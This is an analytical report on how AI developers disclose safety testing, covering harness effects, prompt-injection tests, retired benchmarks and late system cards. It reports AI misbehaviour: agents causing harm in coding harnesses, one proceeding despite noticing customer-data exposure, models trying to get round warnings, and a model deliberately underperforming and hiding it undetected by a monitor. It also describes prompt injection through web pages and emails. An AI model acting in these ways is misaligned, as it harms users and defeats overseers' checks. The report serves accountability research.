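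The number of working days matters because "a week" can mean three days or seven. The dates matter because they show when a tester lost time to a bug or a change of checkpoint. For tests done by hand, the number of testers would also help, since twelve people can do more testing in a week than one.

The last row is the most important, and only the developer can fill it in. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release, and finished testing o1-preview three days before that model came out. Whether the results could have changed anything depends on when OpenAI decided to release each model, which can't be worked out from the launch dates. STREAM's rule on how long safety staff had to consider the results addresses part of this, but a developer could give its own staff plenty of time and still decide before the outside results arrived.

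Findings that arrive after a release can still be useful if the report labels them as such. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, and published the review on 8 May, three months after the model's launch. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as its updated review anticipated. The review could improve the argument for the model's safety, but it came too late to inform the launch.

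Outside evaluators can't always publish details of their testing time without the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints extracts from its contracts with them. Evaluators must submit publications to OpenAI for approval, and the contract terms are confidential. If a contract sets the dates of access, an evaluator may therefore need OpenAI's permission to reveal how long it had. The extracts set no minimum testing time. METR reports that OpenAI's reviews of its work did not change METR's conclusions, but warns that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

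The developer knows all the dates and can publish them in its own system card. A complete entry might read: "Two testers from an outside evaluator tested the release candidate for eight working days, from 3 to 12 June. They did not finish one of the four tests. We received their findings two days before the release decision."

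## Whether testing a model covers the products built on it

An evaluator with a month's access to the final version of a model can still end up testing it in a form that few customers use. Many safety tests send text to a model and score its reply. Customers reach the same model through a deployment surface, meaning a product or channel such as a chat app, a browser or a programming tool. Each surface has its own harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra through ChatGPT Work, its coding tool Codex, and a programming interface on which other companies build their own products. A new product can change what the model reads, what it can do and which instructions it follows, whereas a Pro version only gives the model more computing power.

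### How new inputs and tools change behaviour

A model that refuses a harmful request in writing may not refuse it when part of the request is a picture. *MMAligner* (2026), a study of models that accept images, compared the same unsafe requests as text alone and as text with an image. With the image, refusals fell by 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and by 22% for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. Both models classified at least 97% of the paired prompts as having the same intent, so the drop apparently didn't happen because the image obscured the harmful intent.

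Other models react differently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models under eight image conditions. Five refused openly harmful text more than 90% of the time, whatever image came with it. One model's refusals fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when the researchers added a harmful image, while another refused least often when there was no image. Results for speech are also mixed. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Microsoft's Phi4 gave somewhat more toxic answers to spoken prompts, while Qwen2 gave more toxic answers to written ones. Developers therefore can't adjust a text-only result by a standard amount, because even the direction of the change depends on the model.

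Browsing and connected accounts expose a model to text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that this "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly through chat and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that agents read. The two sets of attacks weren't identical, so where the instructions appeared may not explain the whole difference. Still, the chat figure alone would have been a poor guide to the model's safety as an agent.

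If a model can run code, a mistaken judgement can do damage. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that suspected a program was malicious and tried it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The folder didn't restrict the program, and ten junk files appeared in the real workspace. The agent would have passed a test that only measured whether it could tell that the program looked suspicious.

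A model with memory can carry private information or an old permission into a task where it doesn't belong. Subagents, which are extra copies of a model that each do part of a job, may have too little information about the whole job to detect that it is harmful.

### The same tests in different harnesses

Feng and colleagues gave 11 models 212 coding tasks with built-in hazards, such as a malicious package or an instruction to expose private data. They ran the models in up to five harnesses and used programs to check for harm, such as a fake password reaching an outside server. Each task also had a harmless version. The table counts only tasks whose harmless version the model completed every time, so a model couldn't look safe because it was unable to do the work. It gives the share of those tasks on which the model caused harm in at least one of four attempts.

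| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 63.6% | Not run | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | Not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the test tasks in both Mini-SWE-agent and Codex, but it caused harm on almost three times as many tasks in Codex as in Mini-SWE-agent. It looks much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when both are tested in Mini-SWE-agent, but more dangerous when they are tested in Codex.

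One possible reason is that Codex, unlike Mini-SWE-agent, instructs models to keep going until they have solved the problem. In one Codex run, Kimi K3 noticed that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because it had been instructed to work autonomously. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. Qwen3.8-Max did worst in Claude Code, not Codex. The researchers turned off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code, so the figures don't describe either product with its protections on.

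*Safety Under Scaffolding* found smaller effects on average. It tested six models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then in three harnesses, and scored 60,112 answers in total. Two of the harnesses, one with simple tools and one in which a second copy of the model criticised the first, each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. The third split each question among subagents and merged their answers, which lowered the score by 7.3 points. Part of that drop came from a change in the question, because the subagents usually didn't see the multiple-choice options.

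Supporters of proportionate testing can point to the two harnesses that hardly changed average scores, but supporters of full accounting can reply that the averages hide large differences between models. On a test of whether models just agree with the user, splitting up the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer couldn't have known before testing whether its own model's score would rise or fall.

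### What OpenAI retested for dots

OpenAI launched dots, its personal AI agents, on 29 September 2026. They run on Astra and can schedule meetings, arrange travel and write software, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and keeps working after the user leaves. Users can talk to a dot or message it in ChatGPT, reach it through Slack or Microsoft Teams, and connect it to more than 4,000 apps, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra card on launch day, whereas it published the card for an earlier agent, Deep Research, after releasing the product.

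OpenAI mainly retested what it expected a persistent agent to change. To test for prompt injection, it sent dots 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. In each run, 166 of the emails were attacks that tried to make the dot reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None succeeded. In a second test, an attacking program kept rewriting a single email in response to the dot's behaviour, and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

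OpenAI tested whether longer jobs made Astra behave worse by giving it simulated deadlines from four minutes to a year, with a clock and a way to wait. Astra tried to get round warnings in 17.2% of runs with the four-minute deadline and 15.0% with the one-year one. OpenAI cautions that Astra spent less simulated time on tasks in the one-year setting, so the lower figure may reflect less engagement. A simulated year also can't show how a dot behaves after a real year of accumulated emails and permissions.

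OpenAI also compared the dots harness with Codex. In simulated office work, severe misbehaviour was slightly less common with dots, at 0.84%. But the two had different rules on when to ask the user for confirmation, and dots put its rules in a stricter place. The comparison is useful to customers, who get the harness and the rules together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

The most worrying result came from a new test of long task sequences. A dot received a first task, five or ten related ones, and then a final task, and had to work out from business records and other clues how its authority had changed. OpenAI found no severe violations, but moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, rose from 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten.

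If each intervening task added the same independent risk, the first figure would imply a risk of 1.8% per task and 16.5% over ten tasks. The actual rate for ten was a little higher, though that may be chance. At 1.8% per task, a dot would have a 59% chance of at least one violation over 50 tasks, which an always-on agent could finish quickly. This is only an extrapolation, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to such violations. But a test that gave the dot one task at a time would not have revealed the pattern.

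OpenAI carried forward Astra's results on biology and hacking ability and referred readers to the main card, but it did check that its safeguards against hacking worked similarly in both harnesses. They blocked 92% of exploit development and red-teaming requests in each, and 87.5% of high-risk hacking activity with dots compared with 85% in the baseline setup. The appendix has no such comparison for biology. It also has no entry for AI self-improvement, the third area of dangerous ability in the main card, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI carried that result forward or overlooked it.

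### What no successes in 100 runs supports

If each run of 500 emails independently has a probability *p* of at least one successful attack, the chance of no successes in 100 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. OpenAI's result therefore supports a failure rate below about 3% per run, at 95% confidence, for attacks like the ones it used.

The true rate could be zero, but a product with a 1% rate would still have a 37% chance of a clean result. If a million users each received a similar batch of emails, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 successful attacks. OpenAI would need almost 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

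The 16,600 attack emails aren't independent trials, because the same program wrote them all and emails in the same run reached the same dot. The test therefore doesn't support the upper limit of about 0.02% per email that counting them separately would give. OpenAI also describes its 100 runs as "valid" without saying how many others it discarded or why.

The calculation can't account for better attacks. An internal version of GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, wrote the emails, and OpenAI had used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra to resist such attacks. Astra failed on 0.21% of queries in OpenAI's general tests of hidden instructions. At that rate, about 35 of the 16,600 emails would have succeeded. The emails may have been easier to resist than the test queries, or the rules on confirmation may have made dots safer than Astra alone.

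Human red-teamers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and retested selected scenarios, but it was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch. It judged these acceptable because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. OpenAI had already said, when discussing its browser, that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*.

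The same formula applies to some of OpenAI's other error-free results. Dots made no errors in 151 tasks with misleading hints, which supports an error rate below about 2%. They also responded correctly in all 17 cases in which someone explicitly changed their permissions, but so few cases support only an error rate below 16%.

### Which products get their own report

Few agents come with as much safety information as dots. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Nine reported scores for how well the agent performed its work. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but only four sent substantive comments,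 so the index may be missing some unpublished tests.

Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety categories. Anthropic also breaks down some results by the setting in which the model is used, according to the security vendor SuperAlign. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but the model was more vulnerable as a desktop agent. This breakdown helps readers judge the risk of their own use, whether they use Claude only for coding or let it control a computer.

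Google reported less consistently across its products. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had its own card, but two other Google agents in the index, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise, did not. Staufer and colleagues list Gemini Enterprise among the agents with known security incidents or reported concerns. A separate card lets a developer describe one product's tools in detail, while results broken down by surface make it easier to compare products. With either approach, the developer also needs to name the languages it tested. OpenAI doesn't do this for the emails in its dots test.

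Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, carries out a user's task without asking for approval along the way. It had no safety report of its own, and Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025 security researchers found several weaknesses in the browser, including that text on a malicious web page could act as a command and that specially made links could extract data from connected services. These weaknesses depended on how the browser handled web content and account access, so a card for the underlying model would be unlikely to cover them.

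Companies that build products on someone else's model often can't run every test themselves. HubSpot, which sells business software, lets customers build agents on OpenAI's models, but it can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model. A sensible division of testing would have the model's developer publish results for a few standard harnesses and the company selling the product test what it has added.

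### A grid of tests and surfaces

A coverage table can show which surfaces a developer tested if it has a row for each test and a column for each product or configuration. The next table uses this layout for part of the dots appendix. Each row is a test or area that OpenAI covered for Astra in the main card.

| Test or area | Compared across time budgets | Run in the dots harness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes, by email and with human testers |
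| Obeying an automatic reviewer | Four budgets | Yes, "similar results" without figures |
| Obeying warnings | Four budgets | Unclear |
| Admitting that a search tool is broken | Four budgets | Unclear |
| Severe misbehaviour in office work | No | Yes |
| Safeguards against hacking | No | Yes |
| Biology and hacking ability | No | Carried forward |
| AI self-improvement | No | No entry |
| Unsafe requests with images | No | No entry |

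Two cells are unclear because OpenAI mentions running "the evaluations" in the dots harness only when describing one test, and the phrase could refer to that test or the whole group. Voice would also need a row, since users can talk to dots and the appendix reports no spoken tests. Some blanks may have good explanations. For example, OpenAI might reasonably expect the image results to carry over, but readers would know that only if it wrote "carried forward" in the cell.

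No developer could fill a complete grid. Six features that a product can include or leave out, such as images, voice, browsing, memory, connected accounts and subagents, produce 2⁶ = 64 configurations. Software engineers deal with this problem through pairwise testing, which covers every combination of any two features in far fewer configurations. Six are enough here:

| Configuration | Features switched on |
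|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Images, voice, memory |
| 3 | Images, browsing, memory, subagents |
| 4 | Images, browsing, connected accounts |
| 5 | Voice, browsing, connected accounts, subagents |
| 6 | Voice, memory, connected accounts, subagents |

Across the six configurations, any two features appear together at least once, and each also appears without the other. The tests could still miss a problem that needs three features. For instance, a malicious web page might tell an agent to take a secret from its memory and send it through a connected account, but no configuration has browsing, memory and connected accounts all switched on. A developer should add one that does, since those three features together give an attacker a way to reach the agent, data to steal and a way to send it out.

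The developer can then choose cells where a new result could change a decision. Astra already counted as Critical, OpenAI's highest level, in hacking, so another test of hacking ability in the dots harness couldn't have raised its classification. In biology Astra was one level lower, and its score for predicting virus shell packaging was closest to the Critical threshold. Subagents and several days of work might raise that score, so of the two ability tests that OpenAI carried forward, the biology test was more useful to repeat.

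## Retired tests, and a coverage table for one release

When a developer stops running a safety test, readers lose a way to compare the new model with earlier ones, and they may suspect that the developer dropped the test because of the result.

### Why developers drop tests

The most common reason for retiring a test is saturation, which means that models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag set, in which a model must break into programs to retrieve hidden pieces of text, is a clear example. OpenAI had already replaced one saturated set with 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 96.7% on them by July 2026. A later model could gain at most 3.3 points, and the standard error with 63 challenges is about 2.3 points, so the test could hardly show that the later model was better.

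A retired test could still show that a later model was worse. OpenAI thinks HealthBench, a test of medical advice, is close to the point where higher scores are mostly noise, but it still reported the results for the GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Sol scored 3.8 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI linked the drop to much shorter answers. Readers would not have seen this drop if OpenAI had retired the test.

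Another reason is contamination, which means that a model met the test's answers or related material during training. This can inflate its score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw from memory, and used that one to break in. OpenAI responded by building a test from newer flaws, and Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because the older score pools five attempts and gives partial credit, while the newer one appears to count only complete break-ins.

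Some tests are faulty. In July OpenAI dropped OPQA, a test of AI research skills, after a review found that models couldn't solve some of the problems under the test conditions. It also replaced Monorepo-Bench, a programming test that was becoming saturated, as a measure of AI self-improvement. The Astra card describes how OpenAI reused Monorepo-Bench by telling Astra to do badly on it and hide the fact. A monitor reading Astra's reasoning caught none of the deliberate failures. A test that a model normally does well on is useful for this because staff know roughly what an honest score would be.

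### The seven tests retired with Astra

OpenAI's card for Astra retires three hacking tests, two biology tests and two tests of prompt injection.

| Retired test | Last published result | OpenAI's reason | Final run on Astra published | Older model run on both old and new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal capture-the-flag | GPT-5.6 Sol: 96.7% | Saturated | No | Yes |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | GPT-5.6 models slightly better than earlier ones | Saturated | No | Yes |
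| VulnLMP, long searches for flaws in real software | GPT-5.6 Sol: no complete exploit | Replaced by automated and expert-led tests | No | In part |
| Prompt injection through connected apps | GPT-5.6 models: 99.9% to 100% resisted | Saturated | No | Yes |
| Prompt injection through search and function calls | GPT-5.6 models: 89.7% to 94.6% resisted | Saturated | No | Yes |
| Protein binding | Astra: 0.0% | Software revealed a clue | Yes | Yes |
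| DNA design | Astra: 11.27% | Scores relied on computer predictions | Yes | Yes |

The two biology tests get the fullest explanation. The protein-binding test gives a model five candidate proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target. Exactly one does, but the model isn't told that. OpenAI found that some checkpoints had inferred there was only one from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single_true".

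By a rough calculation, this clue alone could take a model two thirds of the way to the danger line of 30%. If an answer counts only when the model picks exactly the right set from the five candidates, a model guessing at random among the 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets has about a 3% chance of being correct. If the clue shows that there is only one binder, a model guessing a single binder has a 20% chance.

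Astra's final score of 0.0% is odd for the same reason, since picking one candidate at random would have scored about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Perhaps Astra usually chose several candidates or none, or something in the test broke. OpenAI doesn't explain the drop, but it should, because its other tests found that Astra can deliberately underperform without being detected when told to. Nothing suggests that it did so here.

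In the DNA test, models compete against a free design program to design sequences that certain proteins should bind strongly. Astra won 11.27% of 550 contests, compared with 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The danger threshold was 90%. The designs were scored by a prediction program rather than tested in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that future models might raise their scores by copying the program's mistakes, which would be hard to distinguish from real progress in biology.

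OpenAI ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the two old tests and the three that replaced them, so readers can see how the change affected the comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on both old tests, while Astra did better on two of the three new ones. A reader with only the old results would think that biological design ability had fallen slightly from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

A test can also change without being retired. OpenAI kept its test of virus shell packaging, but the setup it described in its July card had a graphics processor and 1,000 sequences to predict, while the one in its September card had an ordinary processor and 1,100 sequences. OpenAI didn't point out the change, and it listed the same score for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.529, in both cards, so readers can't tell whether it reran the older model in the new setup. It handled a change to SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software,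 much better. It said that the public grading program couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash, described its own fix and reported the problem to the test's maintainers.

### Do inconvenient tests get retired?

Most of the Astra retirements don't look like an attempt to hide danger, since a company trying to do that would drop the tests on which its models looked most dangerous. The models had scored far below the danger lines on both biology tests. The capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench tested for High hacking ability, which OpenAI already accepted that its models had.

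VulnLMP fits the pattern least. OpenAI used it in July as evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical, and later retired it in the card that placed Astra at Critical.

The case for retiring the test of prompt injection through search and function calls is more doubtful. OpenAI called the test saturated, but in its last published results GPT-5.6 Luna still failed to resist about one attack in ten. Astra may have scored close to 100% on it, but OpenAI published no score. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on the replacement test, which uses GPT-Red, resisting 96.23% of attacks compared with 91.0% on the old test. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on the replacement.

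An outside test suggests that the improvement is real but the problem remains. The security company Gray Swan estimated that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its seven-point launch summary, describes Astra as much more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol but doesn't mention that two of the tests had been retired. Running the old test one last time would have settled the matter with little effort.

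The worry applies more strongly to two tests that OpenAI is only considering retiring: a quiz on unwritten laboratory knowledge, and TroubleshootingBench, in which models look for errors in experts' protocols. Astra scored above the danger line on three of the four tests for High biological danger, including these two, if refusals count as successes on one of the three. If OpenAI retired both without replacing them, Astra would be above the line on one remaining test and below it on the other.

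OpenAI again gives saturation as its reason. That is plausible for the quiz, on which Astra's adjusted score was 90%, but less so for TroubleshootingBench, on which it was 63.5%. OpenAI's argument for saturation in July was that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below GPT-5.5, possibly because of noise. But scores can stop rising because the remaining questions are faulty or because models have stopped improving at the skill, and only the first is a good reason to drop the test. OpenAI could find out which explanation is right by asking experts to check the questions that every model gets wrong.

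"Saturated" also means something different for a test of dangerous ability than for a test of safe behaviour. A model that saturates a prompt injection test has resisted nearly every attack, while a model that saturates a hacking test can do nearly everything the test's designers worried about. A retirement notice should therefore state whether the last score was above the level considered dangerous.

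Companies can also report a saturated test and explain its limits. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and relied on simulation. Because Anthropic kept the test and published the result, readers can disagree with how much weight the company gave it.

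### Tests that disappear without a notice

The GPT-5.6 card includes several tests that the Astra card, published eight weeks later, doesn't mention. The clearest example is a forecast of how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules in ChatGPT. Staff took real conversations, had the new model write the last reply, and graded those replies. They predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and that mental health violations would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

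OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecast for GPT-5.5 against what had happened, because it had changed its method. It promised to make such checks a priority for future cards. The Astra card contains neither a new ChatGPT forecast nor a check of the old one, and gives no reason. It does report a simulation of programming work by OpenAI's employees, but that doesn't measure what ordinary users would see in ChatGPT. No evidence links the omission to the small predicted rise in sexual content.

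Four other tests are missing from the Astra card. Two covered whether the model accidentally overwrites users' data and whether it asks for confirmation while using a computer. OpenAI may have replaced both with its newer office-work tests, but doesn't say so. The other two were METR's time-horizon estimate and the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

The absence of the institute's tests is surprising, because Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in seven of ten attempts but had never completed a second, similar one, and readers would want to know whether Astra could. The institute's comments on Astra mention long simulated hacking runs and cyber evaluations that it intended to carry out, so it may have results that OpenAI didn't include, or it may not have finished testing.

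A company can also keep a test but disclose less about it. Simula found that Anthropic's June card no longer gave some details about contaminated training data, although it still disclosed more about contamination than the OpenAI and Google cards in the comparison. Simula's summary lists no test that Google retired. The best-documented Google case is still the two RE-Bench tasks that the company left out for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

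The change log that Anthropic added to its June card records edits as small as the removal of a footnote or the single word "further". A similar log of tests added, changed and dropped from one card to the next would make it much easier to spot tests that would otherwise be dropped without mention.

### What to do before retiring a test

Before retiring a test, a developer should run it one last time on the new model and publish the score, with a reason readers can check. It should also run at least one older model on both the old test and its replacement. OpenAI gave a reason for all seven tests it retired with Astra, but published a final score for only two.

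The overlap matters because a new version of a test can be easier or harder than the old one. The security firm Irregular regularly updates FrontierCyber, a set of hacking challenges on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on the version used in September. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15.0%), so Astra's score was about two and a half times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges (9.6%) on the version used in July, and comparing Astra's September score with that one would have made the improvement look fourfold.

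Developers can also keep some of the old questions in the new test. OpenAI did this with MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems that combines the most informative old tasks with newer ones. If OpenAI reported the scores on the old tasks separately, readers could compare models across both versions.

Running an automated test one last time usually takes little time or effort. Supporters of proportionate testing might still object that this is wasted on a test the developer has already judged useless. OpenAI had a better excuse for skipping a last run of VulnLMP, whose runs lasted several days and needed supervision. A final score from a badly broken test could mislead people, but a warning beside the score would usually be enough to prevent that.

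OpenAI says it was already working on replacements for the biology pair before it began testing Astra. If so, Astra's results can't have caused the decision to replace them. A dated test plan would let others confirm the timing.

### A coverage table for the GPT-6 family

The next table shows test coverage for the whole Astra card, including its appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots. To keep it readable, it groups related tests and shows only their status. "Not stated" means that the card gives neither a result nor a specific reason for leaving the test out, though OpenAI may still have run it.

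| Test group | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in text | Run | Run | Run | Not stated |
| Harmful requests with images | Run | Run | Run | Not stated |
| Health advice and factual errors | Run | Run | Run | Not stated |
| Jailbreaks | Run | Run | Run | Carried forward |
| Prompt injection | Run | Run | Run | Run, with new tests |
| Obeying restrictions and reporting honestly | Run | Run | Run | Run, harness partly unclear |
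| Harmful side effects in office work | Run | Not stated | Not stated | Run |
| Simulated programming work at OpenAI | Run | Run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | Run | Not stated | Not stated | Carried forward |
| Control over written reasoning | Run | Run | Omitted by precedent | Carried forward |
| Evading monitors | Run, five kinds of test | Run, three of five | Not stated | Run, one of five |
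| Biology, High level | Run | Run | Run | Carried forward |
| Biology, Critical level | Run | Run | Exempted: scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on High tests | Carried forward |
| Hacking, automated tests | Run, six tests | Run, five of six | Run, five of six | Carried forward |
| Hacking, expert-led tests | Run | Not stated | Not stated | Carried forward |
| AI self-improvement | Run, five tests | Run, two of five | Run, two of five | Not stated |
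| Safeguards against misuse | Run | Run, refusals only | Run, refusals only | Run, hacking only |
| Outside evaluators | Run | Not stated | Not stated | Run, red-teaming only |
| Two older biology tests | Retired after a final run | Retired | Retired | Retired |
| Five older hacking and prompt injection tests | Retired, no final score | Retired | Retired | Retired |
| Five tests reported for GPT-5.6 but missing for Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

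Leaving aside the last three rows, 15 of the 72 cells are "not stated": six for GPT-6 Luna, five for dots, four for GPT-6 Sol and none for Astra. OpenAI explains two of Luna's omissions in the text, which could lead readers to think it tested everything else. They would have to compare the headings in the appendix with those in the main card to find the other six.

Some of the gaps are probably harmless. OpenAI describes the dots appendix as a supplement to Astra's results, and may have meant those results to cover harmful requests and health advice. Labeling those categories "carried forward" would make that clear.

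The gap in office work is harder to excuse. OpenAI's previous small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, caused harmful side effects in 19.7% of the office-work tests without a policy on asking for approval, and in 7.2% with one. Astra's much better result is weak evidence about how the smaller models tend to behave. Companies that choose GPT-6 Luna to save money on office tasks have no published result for it on these tests.

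OpenAI concludes that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are both below its High level for AI self-improvement, but it reports only two of the five tests it used for Astra. The missing three cover training small language models, improving existing ones and solving machine-learning problems. Astra was below High, so the conclusion is probably right if the smaller models did worse than Astra on the two reported tests. OpenAI could have given that reason in a sentence, as it did for Luna's exemption in biology.

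The table also helps trace how OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol below Critical in hacking. OpenAI ran only automated tests on the model and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. The main evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical came from VulnLMP, a test OpenAI has since retired. GPT-6 Sol's rating therefore seems to depend partly on an older model's result from that test, although the card lists VulnLMP only as retired.

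## Releases with a late report, a partial report or none

Readers can spot a dropped test by comparing two system cards, but only if the company published both. Some companies have released models weeks before the report, or without one. Most of the best-known cases occurred in the first half of 2025, when the rules the companies were accused of breaking were their own promises.

### What companies promised to publish

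According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google and other leading developers pledged at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Each report was to include the safety evaluations conducted, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. A G7 code of conduct added a similar promise that October.

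At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety commitments. They also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing their models.

These promises have large exceptions. The 2023 pledge doesn't cover models weaker than the best one available. It also covers only evaluations "conducted", so a company that planned twelve tests and ran three could keep its promise by reporting only those three. The Seoul pledge lets a company withhold information that would increase risk or is too commercially sensitive to justify publication, and the company itself decides what qualifies. The passages Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline.

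### Releases from 2025 and 2026

The table lists releases whose reports were late, incomplete or missing, or relied on another model's results.

| Release | Report | What was missing | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI), early 2025 | Weeks after launch | Any report at launch | Not known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), late March 2025 | Six-page card in mid-April, fuller report on 27 June | Any report at launch; red-teaming details in April | The model was a "preview" |
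| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), April 2025 | None planned | The whole report | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI), July 2025 | Card dated 20 August | Any report at launch; tests of automated AI research | Not known |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI), November 2025 | Card dated 17 November | Tests of automated AI research | Not known |
| DeepSeek V4, spring 2026 | No danger tests found by 3 June | Results in every area of danger | Not known |
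| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google), 2026 | Card dated May | New danger tests, except in hacking | No "meaningful new capabilities" |

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the most criticism. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A short card appeared two weeks later. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American think tank, suggested that it lacked results because Google might not have finished testing, or might have decided to hold the results back until the model reached all its users. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also reports Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken commitments was "inaccurate".

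Calling a model a preview is a weak reason to delay its report, because the risk depends on who can use the model. Google had already made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in two of its products and was offering it widely to American college students. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage, and that it kept some safety findings for a separate audit. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project pointed out that Google had last published results from tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model announced that February.

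OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report by saying the model wasn't at the frontier, because o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same week, beat it on many benchmarks. That fits the scope of the White House pledge. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so readers couldn't rely on GPT-4o's safety results. OpenAI could have made a better argument by stating that the results in its newly published o3 report covered GPT-4.1's dangerous abilities, and explaining why. It would still have needed to test GPT-4.1's tendencies separately.

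The exemption for weaker models could also cover most of what a company sells. It would have covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, though OpenAI chose to report on both.

### Google's later reports

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in the same month that it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate report on severe risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google didn't name the outside groups that had tested the model. The Seoul promise to explain how outsiders take part arguably doesn't require names, but without them readers can't ask the groups to confirm what they found.

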